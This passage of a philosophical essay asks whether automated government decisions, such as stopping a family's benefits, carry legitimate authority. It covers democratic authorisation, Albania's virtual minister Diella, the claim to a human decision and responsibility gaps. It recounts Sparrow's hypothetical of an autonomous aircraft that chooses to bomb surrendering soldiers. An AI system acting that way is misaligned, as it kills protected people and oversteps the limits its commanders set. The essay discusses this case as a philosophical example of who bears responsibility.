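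Much of Frost's argument depends on whether real agencies work like this. Frost draws on empirical studies of how administrators interact, but officials can also teach one another bad habits, such as treating every late form as a sign of fraud. An officer who signs 3,000 stops a month will have little time to notice seasonal workers. Frost's argument gives the agency a good reason to keep experienced staff who see enough cases to spot problems and have the standing to report them. These staff could spot problems by reading a sample of the files, without deciding every case.

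### Can anyone decide in the public's name?

Volokh doubts that even a human official can meet the standard. He imagines a friend who buys him a present and sincerely tries to choose what he would like. Even if he has told the friend a good deal about his tastes, the friend may choose wrongly, and Volokh would not call the choice his own unless the present was exactly what he would have picked. A whole population is much harder to represent because its members want different things. Dorfman and Harel reply that officials need only be "sufficiently representative", and that people who disagree about policies may share a view about procedures. Volokh thinks each such concession makes it less plausible that the state's actions are really the citizens' own.

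Existing institutions raise further problems. Jurors perform a clearly public act when they decide whether someone goes to prison. Yet they apply their own views of what is reasonable, they have no continuing practice with other juries, and it would be a crime for a politician to try to guide them. Independent regulators are also a problem, because legislatures deliberately protect them from political direction. Dorfman and Harel accept such bodies because, they argue, the public may choose to release experts from the duty to defer when this better serves the general interest. Volokh objects that they set no clear limit to this exception.

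His target is the case against privatisation, but the exception matters for software as well. If the public may free a panel of economists from political guidance because they set interest rates better, it could apparently free a program for the same reason. A defender can answer that the economists still use judgement on the public's behalf and that a program does not. The example of the jury gives that answer some support, because jurors are at least people who can weigh a case. But the defender has then replaced deference with human judgement as the test, which needs a separate argument.

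Fisher (2024), in a review of *Reclaiming the Public*, worries that if the state's decisions really are mine, I will find it harder to disown them. Someone who despises a harsh benefits rule may prefer to say that the government did this to her neighbours, and that she had no part in it. Fisher also thinks the book treats the public and the state as the same thing, when unions, religious communities and residents' associations are public too. In her view, such groups help turn individual opinions into a public voice that officials can hear.

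### Traffic lights, lotteries and learned rules

Machines already give binding orders. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that traffic lights long ago replaced policemen at junctions. A driver must stop at a red light at three in the morning, even though no official has considered whether stopping makes sense then. In 1969 the United States drew birth dates from a jar to set the order in which it would conscript young men, so a man could go to war before his neighbour without anyone having judged that he should.

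These examples suggest that a legislature can adopt an algorithm in the same way it adopts a rule. It chooses the procedure in advance, and that choice makes the procedure's later outputs binding. If parliament itself enacts the income limit, the margin of tolerance and the formula for averaging wages, a program that applies them seems to act in the name of the public no less than an officer who does the same calculation.

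Dorfman and Harel can reply that their case for deference starts from tasks that leave broad discretion, and a traffic light has none. The lottery is a little different, since no one knew beforehand whose birthday would come up. But everyone could understand the procedure, and it was fair because there was no reason for choosing one man over another.

A program that learns its own rule from past cases does not closely resemble either of them. Suppose parliament authorised the agency to stop payments whenever a learned risk score passed 80. Parliament would have chosen that threshold without knowing what kinds of family would exceed it, and a retrained version of the program might pick out different ones. This could be called delegation, as when parliament lets an agency write detailed rules, except that officials know what they have written. Before the program's rule could fairly count as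 the public's, the director who answers for the system would have to find out what the program had learned and adopt it as policy.

### An unbroken chain back to the people

German constitutional law has a less demanding way of linking decisions to the public. Engel explains that an exercise of state power should have both substantive and personal legitimacy. Substantive legitimacy comes from the law that the official applies, and a statute must explicitly permit any interference with freedom or property. Personal legitimacy comes from the official's appointment. Voters elect parliament, parliament chooses the government, and officials take office with the government's consent. Lawyers call this an unbroken chain of legitimation and associate the doctrine mainly with the constitutional scholar Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde.

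The chain requires the benefits officer to hold her post through a series of decisions that starts with an election, and to apply a law that parliament passed. She doesn't have to share or even know the public's outlook, so the chain avoids Volokh's problem with the present. It would also rule out the contractor's employee with the uncancelled login.

Software could occupy two places in this chain. The first is that of the last office-holder, as though the minister had appointed it. The minister could give it instructions and switch it off. But an appointment also imposes duties, and an official who neglects hers may be disciplined or dismissed as a penalty. Switching off a program does not penalise anyone unless the people who ran it suffer for it.

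It seems more natural to treat the program as a tool. The chain of legitimacy then ends with the official who puts it into use, just as it ends with the authority that installs a traffic light. On this reading, automation would not remove personal legitimacy, although German statutes separately limit fully automated administrative acts.

However, people outside the chain of authority may have made some of the important choices. Engel describes a test of four large language models on three versions of the trolley problem, in which one can save five people by letting or making one die. All four were readier than human participants to divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. In the other two versions, which involved pushing someone off a bridge and sacrificing a patient, one model was very reluctant to intervene while the other three were willing. Their makers had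 given them different, undisclosed moral leanings. Choosing between benefit claims is very different from these dilemmas, but a ministry that changed supplier might also change how its software treated hard cases, without any office-holder deciding that it should.

German law sometimes lets private bodies exercise delegated powers, for instance because they have superior expertise, but each exception needs an explicit justification. The same approach would suit software. A ministry would have to identify the choices it was leaving to the supplier and explain why the supplier should make them.

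The philosopher Arthur Applbaum argues that only a group agent can rule by right. A group agent is a collective that can form and carry out its own purposes, and to rule by right it must count the people it governs among its free members. A government that cannot act coherently lacks the right to rule, even if voters chose it properly. Software alone does not qualify, because citizens are not members of it. A government that uses software might still qualify, provided it can direct what the software does. Applbaum's account is therefore a reason not to hand the state over to a machine, but it has much less bearing on whether the agency may use one to stop a payment.

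### Who may authorise automated power?

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions often mistake fairness, accuracy, efficiency or expertise for a right to decide. In their example, someone who would manage a friend's money far better than the friend does still has no right to take over the friend's bank account. They are concerned with new power, such as the influence over pretrial detention that COMPAS gave its makers, and do not ask every company or agency to earn its existing powers again.

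They test three theories that philosophers have used to justify the state. The first is consent, which must be voluntary and informed. A defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores, and many people do not know that a program is involved. Poorer people also have fewer alternatives, so a system based on consent would leave them more exposed to illegitimate power. Consent may work for services that people can easily do without, but legitimacy matters least for those services.

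Public reason, John Rawls's name for reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, does somewhat better. He applied it mainly to the basic structure of society, such as voting rights and freedom of speech, but designing software requires more detailed choices. A program that predicts reoffending can wrongly mark people as dangerous or as safe, and adjusting it to make fewer mistakes of one kind usually produces more of the other. Reasonable people disagree about the right balance because they weigh safety, lost jobs and broken families differently, so reasons that everyone accepts will not settle the matter.

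Democratic authorisation can cope with this disagreement because it requires citizens to have equal influence over who decides and within what limits, but not to agree on the result. Parliaments already authorise insurers to sell policies, and they set capital requirements and ban discrimination without fixing anyone's premium. They could regulate automated systems in a similar way, leaving technical choices to experts. In the 2025 journal version, Stone and Mittelstadt call democratic authorisation a more promising and broadly applicable basis than the other two.

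They acknowledge that citizens never have equal influence in any society, since wealth and education give some more say than others. They conclude that legitimacy comes in degrees, so even an imperfect process can confer some. This is sensible, but it makes their standard hard to apply, because they do not say how much inequality would make a decision illegitimate. The insurance example also leaves open whether a system is legitimate if experts may choose the margin of tolerance within a very general law, since citizens will then have authorised the system without having a say in much of what it does.

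### Leaving citizens out of the argument

One version of this worry draws on the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who thinks people govern themselves only if they can, on reflection, endorse the laws they must obey as at least reasonable. Citizens in any large democracy must often defer to others, but Lafont objects to blind deference, which leaves them no chance to examine and contest a decision. She therefore criticises proposals to hand decisions to experts or to small groups of randomly chosen citizens, and other theorists have extended her criticism to algorithms.

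On this view, automation can remove a political question from debate by making it look technical. A government that wants to recover overpaid benefits has to decide how much evidence it needs before demanding money. If it puts the answer into a program, the public may not learn that there was a choice. This happened with Australia's Robodebt scheme. A parliamentary inquiry found that much of the harm arose because the people affected had taken no part in designing the scheme. They organised only after the demands had arrived.

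Ministries also hid choices in regulations long before they had computers, and the public does not have time to debate every setting. Robert Goodin has replied to Lafont that people should judge blind deference by its degree rather than reject all of it. Few citizens need to deliberate about how a program sorts reports of broken street lamps, but they have a much stronger claim to debate one that demands repayment from poor families. Having an officer approve each demand would do little to satisfy that claim if nobody had debated the rule she applied. The objection therefore supports public debate before a system starts work more than it supports human approval afterwards.

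### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a computer program called Diella would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement. Diella had been helping people use the government's website since the start of the year, through an avatar in traditional dress. Rama promised that it would make government tenders completely free of corruption. At the time the government gave few details of how people would oversee Diella's work.

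The president's decree was more cautious than the announcement, making Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. The opposition Democratic Party still called the arrangement unconstitutional. Under Albania's constitution, only someone eligible to sit in parliament may become a minister, and a program can't stand for election. In a video shown to parliament later that month, the avatar replied for the government that the constitution refers to duties and accountability and doesn't mention flesh and blood.

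This reply doesn't help the government much, because a program cannot have the duties or be accountable. The decree offers a better defence. If Rama is responsible, the chain of legitimation runs from the voters through parliament to him, and Diella is a tool with a ministerial title. The constitutional objection would then apply to the title more than to the use of software. Whether a prime minister can really answer for thousands of tenders is an older question about ministerial responsibility.

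But the promise of clean tenders makes the defence harder to sustain. Rama was offering a minister whom no politician could bribe or pressure, which is attractive in a country with a long record of corruption in public contracts. The less he intervenes in the awards, the less sense it makes to treat them as his decisions. If he can intervene, he can answer for them, but bidders again have to trust a politician. Independent regulators face a similar difficulty, and legislatures usually deal with it by appointing named members who must publish their reasons and defend them in court. A company that loses a tender because of Diella's scoring would need to know who chose the criteria. Under the decree, that is the prime minister, but this is convincing only if he or his officials actually chose them.

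## Do people have a claim to be judged by another person?

Albania's opposition objected to Diella on behalf of the whole public. The family that loses its benefits might have a more personal complaint, that it was entitled to have another person consider its case. European data protection law recognizes a right of this kind. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), which argues against such a right, notes that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely.

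Some defenders of the claim think people notice things that software misses. Others think being judged by an equal matters even when that person notices nothing the software would miss.

### What a general rule leaves out

Suppose the mother has managed her brother's money since he had a stroke, and his pension arrives in her account every month. Under the regulations, every regular payment into a household's accounts counts as income, a rule meant to catch hidden earnings. The agency's form has fields for the source and amount of each payment, but none for whose money it is. The program applies the rule correctly when it adds up the payments, calculates that the family is over the limit and stops its benefits.

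Aristotle describes this kind of failure in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to use general terms, he says, but on some subjects no general statement is right in every case, so lawmakers knowingly settle for what is usually right. When their words fit a case badly, equity corrects the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have if he had been present. Aristotle compares equity to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to follow the shape of a stone. His example in the *Rhetoric* is a law against wounding people with iron. Its wording covers a man who hits someone while wearing a ring, though he has not really committed that offence.

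An officer who hears about the brother can see that his pension is not the kind of income the legislature had in mind. But her judgment helps the family only if the regulations let her depart from the form.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can serve it. A program trained on past files has to generalise, and more facts about a case only let it use a narrower category. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects that predictive software in the courts draws its credibility from what is true of populations, whereas the law has traditionally claimed to look closely at the individual.

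### Would better software be enough?

Suppose the agency replaces its form with a language model that reads the mother's own account, works out that the pension belongs to her brother and makes an exception. Audits show that the model finds such cases more often than officers do. If individual justice matters because rules sometimes give the wrong result, the agency has a reason to prefer the model. Aristotle's test is what the lawmaker would have decided, and it doesn't require a person to work that out.

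Binns's definition seems to rule the program out because the program still generalises, but officers generalise too, and nobody could decide a case without doing so. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer has argued that even judgements which look individual rest on generalisations. If the officer believes the mother because her story is detailed and her bank statements fit it, the officer is relying on what detailed stories and matching statements have usually meant.

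A defender of Binns could say that people can recognise a consideration as relevant even though no earlier case contained it. That may be true, but it is a claim about ability, and such claims can go out of date. Lisa Herzog's *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), an article about Hannah Arendt and algorithms, gives the example of a program that invents recipes but cannot realise that the guests would rather order pizza and talk about their relationship problems. Herzog explained this by saying that artificial intelligence works in one domain at a time, but general-purpose language models have made that explanation much less convincing.

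Sabera's *Beyond “Fairness”* starts from negative retributivism, the view that the state may punish people only if they deserve it and no more than they deserve. She argues that predictive tools such as COMPAS infringe a defendant's right to be treated as an individual. If he gets a longer sentence because people with similar records went on to reoffend, he is being punished for their conduct, whatever the software can notice about him and however accurate its prediction is. But a judge who made the same inference in her head would wrong him in the same way. So the argument limits what may count against a defendant, but it doesn't settle whether a person must judge him.

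Individual justice therefore gives the family a claim to whatever handles unusual cases best. As long as a person does that best, individual justice supports the review version of the accountable-person condition, since most families fit the form and the others can say that they do not, though some will not know that they should. Binns warns that agencies may apply human judgement unevenly, so that some people get individual justice and others get only the rule. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, a preprint on replacing civil servants with software, raises a similar concern that automated eligibility tools mishandle atypical cases and weaken people's claim to individual consideration. If review depends on complaints, confident and well-advised people will get most of it, so spot checks on uncontested files would help.

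### Discretion as a protection and a danger

An officer who is free to make an exception for the brother's pension is also free to make one for a family she likes. Aristotle saw this danger, and at the start of the *Rhetoric* he says that laws should settle as much as they can and leave as little as possible to judges. Lawmakers have time to think and deal with general questions about the future, while judges face particular people, and friendship, hatred or self-interest may cloud their view. He wanted equity for the cases that the law could not settle in advance, a smaller role than its modern admirers often give it.

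Binns treats consistency as a separate part of justice that must be accommodated alongside individual justice. If one officer exempts the pension and her colleague does not, two similar families end up with different incomes because different officers handled their cases. Human judges can also be badly inconsistent.

In *When the State Meets the Street*, the political theorist Zacka (2018) argues that good policy depends on front-line officials who stay alert to several values, but that the daily pressure of the work pushes them to specialise in one. Some come to see themselves mainly as enforcers and look for cheats. Some become carers who devote themselves to a few clients, and others process files with indifference. The mother's chances may depend on which kind of official she meets.

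Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, suggests thinking of government software as one of these officials rather than as a neutral source of information. She argues that it often behaves like the indifferent kind and can make an agency's moral outlook too uniform. In an office of varied temperaments, a carer may question what an enforcer has done. When every office runs the same program, a blind spot about relatives' pensions affects every family in that position, and no colleague sees the case differently. This is a good reason to keep people with different outlooks somewhere in the process, but a weaker reason to let one of them decide alone, because variety does not help a family whose only contact is with an enforcer.

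An agency that uses software still exercises discretion. Somebody chose to leave ownership off the form, and that choice affected more families than any officer's mood did. If officers abuse their discretion, the remedy may be to have several people share it. Herzog recognises that private gain and other improper motives can influence a single decision-maker, and says the better alternative to an algorithm may often be a varied group who discuss the case face to face as equals. An agency could hardly convene such a group for each of 3,000 families a month, but it could for appeals.

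### Judges who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) propose that judgement in a democracy should be role-reversible, meaning that whoever judges should also be vulnerable to the process of judgement and its effects. They expect the argument from human insight to weaken as technology improves, and want one that will not. According to the Jotwell review, the judge should be able to say that the decision applies limits we have placed on ourselves, which someone else happens to face this time, and the person judged should be able to say that the process belongs to all of us, though someone else happens to be carrying it out. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility has value even if it does not make decisions more accurate.

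Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors respond as human beings and not as officials, so using a jury is a way to acknowledge the burden judgement places on people, even when a judge sitting alone would have reached the same verdict. They joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once it has robot defendants. In the Jotwell review, Frank Pasquale applies the idea to welfare as well. He says bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what losing benefits is like. That person must also decide the case, he adds, so it isn't enough to employ people who gather facts for a machine.

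Many human judges will never face the charges they try. A prosperous judge is unlikely to steal food, and a benefits officer with a secure salary may never need to claim benefits. If role reversal requires a real chance of changing places, much of the existing legal system fails the test. If it requires only that the same law would apply to the judge, nearly every judge passes. But the requirement is then close to the equality Anatole France mocked, in which the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges.

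An intermediate reading is more plausible. The officer may never claim the allowance but, unlike the program, she could fall ill, lose her job or have a brother who has a stroke. This reading helps explain why juries bring in people from many walks of life, and it suggests that a welfare tribunal should include people who have claimed benefits. Sharing these risks does not ensure that the officer will sympathise with anyone, because people who have escaped hardship are sometimes especially hard on those who have not.

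In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023), Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that role reversal is valuable because it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such end could be stopping judges from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves. A program has no comfort of its own to protect, so it may not need this restraint. He nonetheless opposes AI judges in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) because their outputs lack proper rationales. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can insist that role reversal matters for its own sake, but this will not persuade anyone who values it only for what it achieves.

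Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later also argued, in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), that role reversal makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, makes the weaker claim that mercy is "far harder to automate" than justice. It explains that justice gives people what they deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved and legal rules cannot fully account for it.

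If a program canceled one debt in every hundred at random, few people would call that mercy. Mercy seems to require someone who is entitled to insist on the debt and chooses not to out of concern for the debtor. But the mother is asking for justice rather than mercy, because she says the pension is not her income. She would need mercy if the agency had overpaid her and she had spent the money on rent. A person could grant it after the program had issued the demand for repayment, much as heads of state pardon people whom courts have convicted.

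Mercy therefore requires only the review version, but role reversal requires the case-by-case version. If everyone who faces judgement is entitled to a judge who could have been in their place, review on appeal is not enough, because people who never appeal would not get such a judge. The role-reversal argument is most convincing for criminal trials, where citizens condemn one of their own, and much weaker for a monthly check of income against a limit.

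### Being addressed and being heard

Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) offers a different explanation of what might be missing from an automated order. Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You could tell him that you are in pain, which gives him the same reason to move that anybody would have to relieve pain. Or you could demand that he get off, which presupposes that you have the standing to make the demand and that he is answerable to you. Darwall argues that people who address demands to one another, unlike people who use threats or shoves, thereby recognise each other as able to make and answer demands.

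The agency's letter asking the family to repay three months of benefits looks like a demand. If a program wrote it and no person takes responsibility for it, the mother cannot say "you have no right to that money" to anyone who could understand the objection. She would have to work around the letter, as she would bad weather.

Darwall was not writing about software, and applying his idea this way assumes that the program makes the demand. Usually the institution using the program makes it, just as a council uses a parking ticket to address a driver, who can write back. The agency can use a program in the same way, provided the family can reach someone who can consider its reply and withdraw the demand. This supports the review version. Whether it could support the institutional version depends on whether an agency can itself be addressed as a "you" or only employs people who can.

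In *How Law Protects Dignity* (2012), Jeremy Waldron treats dignity as a high rank that a few people once held and everyone now has. Legal procedure respects it by giving people a hearing before an impartial tribunal, letting them present evidence and argument, and giving them reasons that respond to what they said. In an earlier essay, he contrasted this with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. An inspector can assess the house thoroughly without a hearing, because it has no point of view to present.

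On this view, a program that stops payments after comparing two records treats the family much as the inspector treats the house. A program that invited the mother's arguments and answered each one would be harder to classify. Waldron wants somebody to pay attention to the mother's point of view, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine could do that or only produce suitable replies. Officials don't always pay that attention either, such as when they approve stopping payments without opening the file.

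Courts have sometimes given dignity little weight. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the United States Supreme Court held that the government could end a man's disability benefits without first giving him an evidentiary hearing. The Court weighed his interest and the risk of error against the cost of further safeguards. Pasquale complains that courts using this test have often ignored how shortened procedures affect claimants' dignity. Under Waldron's argument, courts would have to consider dignity too. Like the review version, his argument requires a hearing for those who want one. It also gives a reason to hold the hearing before payments stop if the claimant lives on them.

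### Arendt and judgement among equals

Herzog wants more than a hearing, and she draws on three ideas from Arendt, a political theorist who wrote about totalitarianism and bureaucracy. Plurality means that people meet as equals who are each different. Natality is their ability to begin something new. Judgement means assessing a particular thing without a ready-made rule, by considering how it looks from other people's standpoints.

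Herzog argues that algorithms conflict with all three. They treat a person as a collection of attributes and rely on past correlations continuing. They also leave people nobody to persuade, so a claimant who wants a different result can only guess which entries on the form will produce it. In social work, she says, a client's life may not fit the questionnaire, and the social worker and client may need to work out together what the help should achieve. Her example of a new beginning is drug policy, which moved from treating addiction as merely a medical problem to considering people's social circumstances. Political struggle brought about this change, and she thinks no program could have started it.

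A benefits office is an unlikely place to find equality, because the officer decides whether the mother gets money she needs. Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by nobody" and placed judgement among equals mainly in politics. Herzog reads her more generously and thinks such judgement is possible wherever people can discuss shared problems on an equal footing, including at work. In Herzog's example, officials lose the daily meeting where they shared out and discussed cases, because software now allocates the work. Like Frost, she fears that they will also lose the chance to rethink what they are doing.

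She accepts algorithms where people agree on the goal and can tell clearly whether a decision succeeded, and she treats her three ideas as considerations that other considerations can outweigh. By that standard, software is mostly suitable for an income test but not for child protection. Her argument supports something like the case-by-case version for social work, with the client taking part in the judgement. It supports the system version for the income test, but the people who answer for the rules must also meet and reconsider them.

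Herzog also expects automation to spare executives but reduce the room for judgement among junior staff and people who depend on understaffed public services. If that happens, being judged by a person could become a privilege.

### Can a machine be anyone's superior?

Niko Kolodny has developed the most detailed recent account of why such differences in standing matter. In the two-part *Rule Over None* (2014) and in *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a claim not to be set beneath other people, as a servant is beneath a master. This explains why someone can object to being in another person's power even when that person is kind. The objection is to being inferior to another person, so the family could not raise it against a flood that ruined them.

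This could count in favour of the machine at the benefits agency. The mother may have to stay polite to an officer who could take a dislike to her, and she may feel her lower position keenly. She does not have to make a program like her. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value the officer because she is a fellow human being, but that is also why she can be the mother's superior, which a program cannot be.

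In Kolodny's theory, however, not every official is a master. An officer who must follow rules and answer to citizens with an equal say over those rules has much less personal power over the mother than a patron would. The program's advantage is mainly over badly supervised officials.

The program also has owners and designers, who hold far more power than any one officer, as Lazar's example of COMPAS illustrates. Replacing thousands of officers with one program may free families from the officers' power but leave them subject to a few much more powerful people whom they never meet. Nobody has to defer to these people in person, so the hierarchy is less humiliating from day to day but much harder to notice.

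A program would avoid this difficulty entirely only if nobody could change it. The people under it would then be equal in having no say. That arrangement might not violate social equality, but a community that valued governing itself would object to it.

For programs that people do control, Kolodny's argument supports the system version. The people who set the margin should be known and should answer to a public whose members have equal influence over them. The argument gives no reason to put an officer in charge of every file, and it counts against giving her wide personal discretion. It does give the family some reason to want an appeal, because a reviewer who can overrule the program limits the designers' power over the family, as long as the designers do not also control the reviewer.

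## If nobody can be blamed for a decision, does it lose authority?

An appeal might get the family its money back but find nobody at fault, because the engineers tested the program properly, the director had good reasons to approve it, and no officer was careless. Some philosophers think software that learns will make such cases common, because it breaks the link between a harm and the people we would normally blame for it. If they are right, many automated decisions may fail the accountable-person condition. But it takes a further argument to show that a decision binds nobody if nobody is to blame for it, and writers on the subject usually leave this unstated.

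### How learning software might create a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) begins with how people ordinarily assign blame for accidents with everyday objects. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because he knew what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thinks an operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user, because the user learns from it what the machine will do.

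This practice relies on the usual conditions for moral responsibility, which are that people had control over what happened and knew, or could have known, the relevant facts. Matthias argues that neither condition holds for learning machines. A conventional program follows instructions that someone wrote, so a programmer can find an error and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read directly. If it keeps learning after the manufacturer has sold it, it also changes its own rules by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Matthias imagines a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

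He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. People are not always available to check a machine's decisions. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. A hospital with a pathologist who could check the diagnoses would not need the program.

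The argument works better for single outcomes than for patterns. Suppose the benefits agency adopts a learning program, and tests suggest that 2 percent of its 3,000 monthly stops will be wrong. The director can expect about 60 wrongful stops a month, though she cannot know that this family will be among them. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that the machine will avoid errors. But we blame a driver who speeds past a school even though he has no idea which child he might hit. Matthias allows in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. The director is similarly responsible for choosing to run a program with a known error rate. If she has a good defence of that choice, she is blameless because she acted reasonably, and the program's unpredictability has little to do with it.

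### Weapons that choose their own targets

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons in surrender. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden, and not because of a malfunction. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

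The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and the more the aircraft learns from experience, the less they can predict or control what it does. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander accepted a risk when she sent the aircraft out, as an artillery officer accepts that shells may land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison is close enough for existing weapons, but a shell does not choose what to hit. As weapons become more autonomous, the commander's orders determine less of what they do, and eventually it becomes unfair to punish her for their actions.

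The remaining candidate for blame is the aircraft itself. Sparrow assumes that holding something responsible requires being able to punish it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy or remorse. An army could dismantle the aircraft, but it is hard to see how this would make it suffer. If a machine could suffer in this way, we would have to care about its destruction as we care about a soldier's death, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone.

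Sparrow says the closest parallel to autonomous weapons is child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too immature to be blamed themselves. An army that used autonomous weapons would either hold nobody responsible for unjust deaths or punish officers for things they could not control. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

He doubts that human approval of each attack will stay practical, since combat is becoming too fast for it and enemies can jam communications. Even while it is practical, it may not solve the problem, because a pilot who relies on software to tell friend from foe has the final say but may take the blame for an identification she had no way to check.

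Sparrow's conclusion depends on a demanding idea of autonomy, in which the machine really makes its own choices. A program that compares tax and benefit records is much closer to the artillery shell. By his reasoning, the people who put it into use are responsible for what it does.

### Is there really a gap?

Himmelreich (2019) says the part of the argument that excuses the commander wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. More generally, he thinks superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. A commander may be unable to choose which truck the aircraft hits, but she can prevent it from hitting any by leaving it in the hangar.

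This sort of control cannot be enough by itself. If it were, a mother would control her adult son's burglaries, since they would not have happened had she never had children. But the commander also knows that the aircraft will probably kill people, and she sends it out for that purpose. Her knowledge and purpose make Himmelreich's position look stronger than Sparrow's comparison with parents, at least for weapons that commanders understand reasonably well.

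Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher summarises Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If we can trace what a machine did to some person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then the demand to blame someone was misplaced and there is still no gap. Tigard also thinks responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to include new technologies.

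The idea of a gap rests on what the overview article *Responsibility Gaps* calls "robust intuitions" that someone should bear responsibility, so Tigard has to persuade us to distrust them. Sometimes we should distrust them, as when people look for a culprit after a storm. But unlike a storm, the program is something people built and switched on to save staff time. When the family insists that somebody must answer for it, they may be responding to the fact that somebody chose to use it, which remains true even if the choice was reasonable.

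Much of the recent debate is about how to describe the problem. On the Blog of the APA, Goetze noted that large teams build and run these systems, so each person's contribution to an error may be tiny. Kiener (2025) argues for "responsibility abundance" rather than a responsibility gap, meaning that many people are responsible for the same harm. That may be little comfort to a family if the agency refers them to the supplier and the supplier refers them back.

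*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The terms suggest a useful distinction between not knowing who is responsible and the wrong people having control. An inquiry might solve the first problem, but the agency would have to change who runs the program to solve the second.

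In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) think the dispute repeats an older one about the importance of reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. Someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about whom we may fairly resent will find responsibility gaps more easily than someone who thinks it is about who owes an explanation.

### What would be bad about a gap?

In a 2022 article, Peter Königs accepted that responsibility gaps may arise but asked why anyone should worry about them. He pointed out that they can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. An engineer who skips the safety tests is still to blame, even if the machine made the decision. Manufacturers therefore still have a reason to be careful.

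Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), replies that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, much as a calamity must bother someone. Königs had anticipated this reply and said that if the definition includes being a problem, he would deny that gaps exist, which turns the disagreement into one about words.

Champagne's more substantial worry is about deterrence. If a robot's choices were its own, investigators could never trace the harm to anything its manufacturer did, and the threat of blame would no longer deter the manufacturer. He compares such a robot to a cartoon revolver whose bullets are little cowboys who decide for themselves where to go. But he also says that nobody has yet built a robot that can make its own decisions. And if a company knew that its product might kill people on a whim, releasing it would be reckless. Champagne recommends either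 keeping such robots off the market or making the people who release them agree in advance to be answerable for them.

Investigators can usually ask whether anyone tested the software that agencies actually use, monitored it and acted on complaints. This makes Königs's position more convincing, provided somebody has the power to investigate. Without that power, an agency that kept no records could describe every careless mistake as an unavoidable accident.

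Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He defines a tragic choice as a conflict between obligations that no decision can resolve, so that any decision leaves a moral stain. His example is a doctor who can save only one of two dying patients, aged 80 and 50. People may deny that such a choice is tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or hand it to somebody else. Handing it over moves the distress to another person, as when social media companies pay moderators to look at horrifying posts all day. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but people would get the full benefit only if they did not blame the hospital's managers for what it chose.

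Danaher restricts this to tragic choices and reliable systems, and he wants people to deliberate openly before they delegate. He suggests that insurance funds could compensate anyone harmed without requiring proof of fault. He recognises that officials might call an ordinary choice tragic to avoid blame. For instance, a government that had cut the benefits budget could present the resulting decisions as a painful conflict between deserving families, even though it could have raised more money.

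Danaher's argument gives a good reason to blame doctors and managers less, but a much weaker one to excuse them from explaining why they chose the machine and how it weighs one patient against another. He sometimes excuses them from this too, because he thinks an opaque system can spare people by hiding the trade-off. For public decisions, that is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that opacity threatens legitimacy.

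### From blame to legitimacy

Matthias is concerned with the injustice of blaming people for what they could not control, and Sparrow with the ethics of war. To reach a conclusion about authority, we need the premise that power is rightful only if others can call someone to answer for its misuse. Sparrow defends a similar premise about war, that someone must be justly responsible for each death. There are at least three grounds for the general premise.

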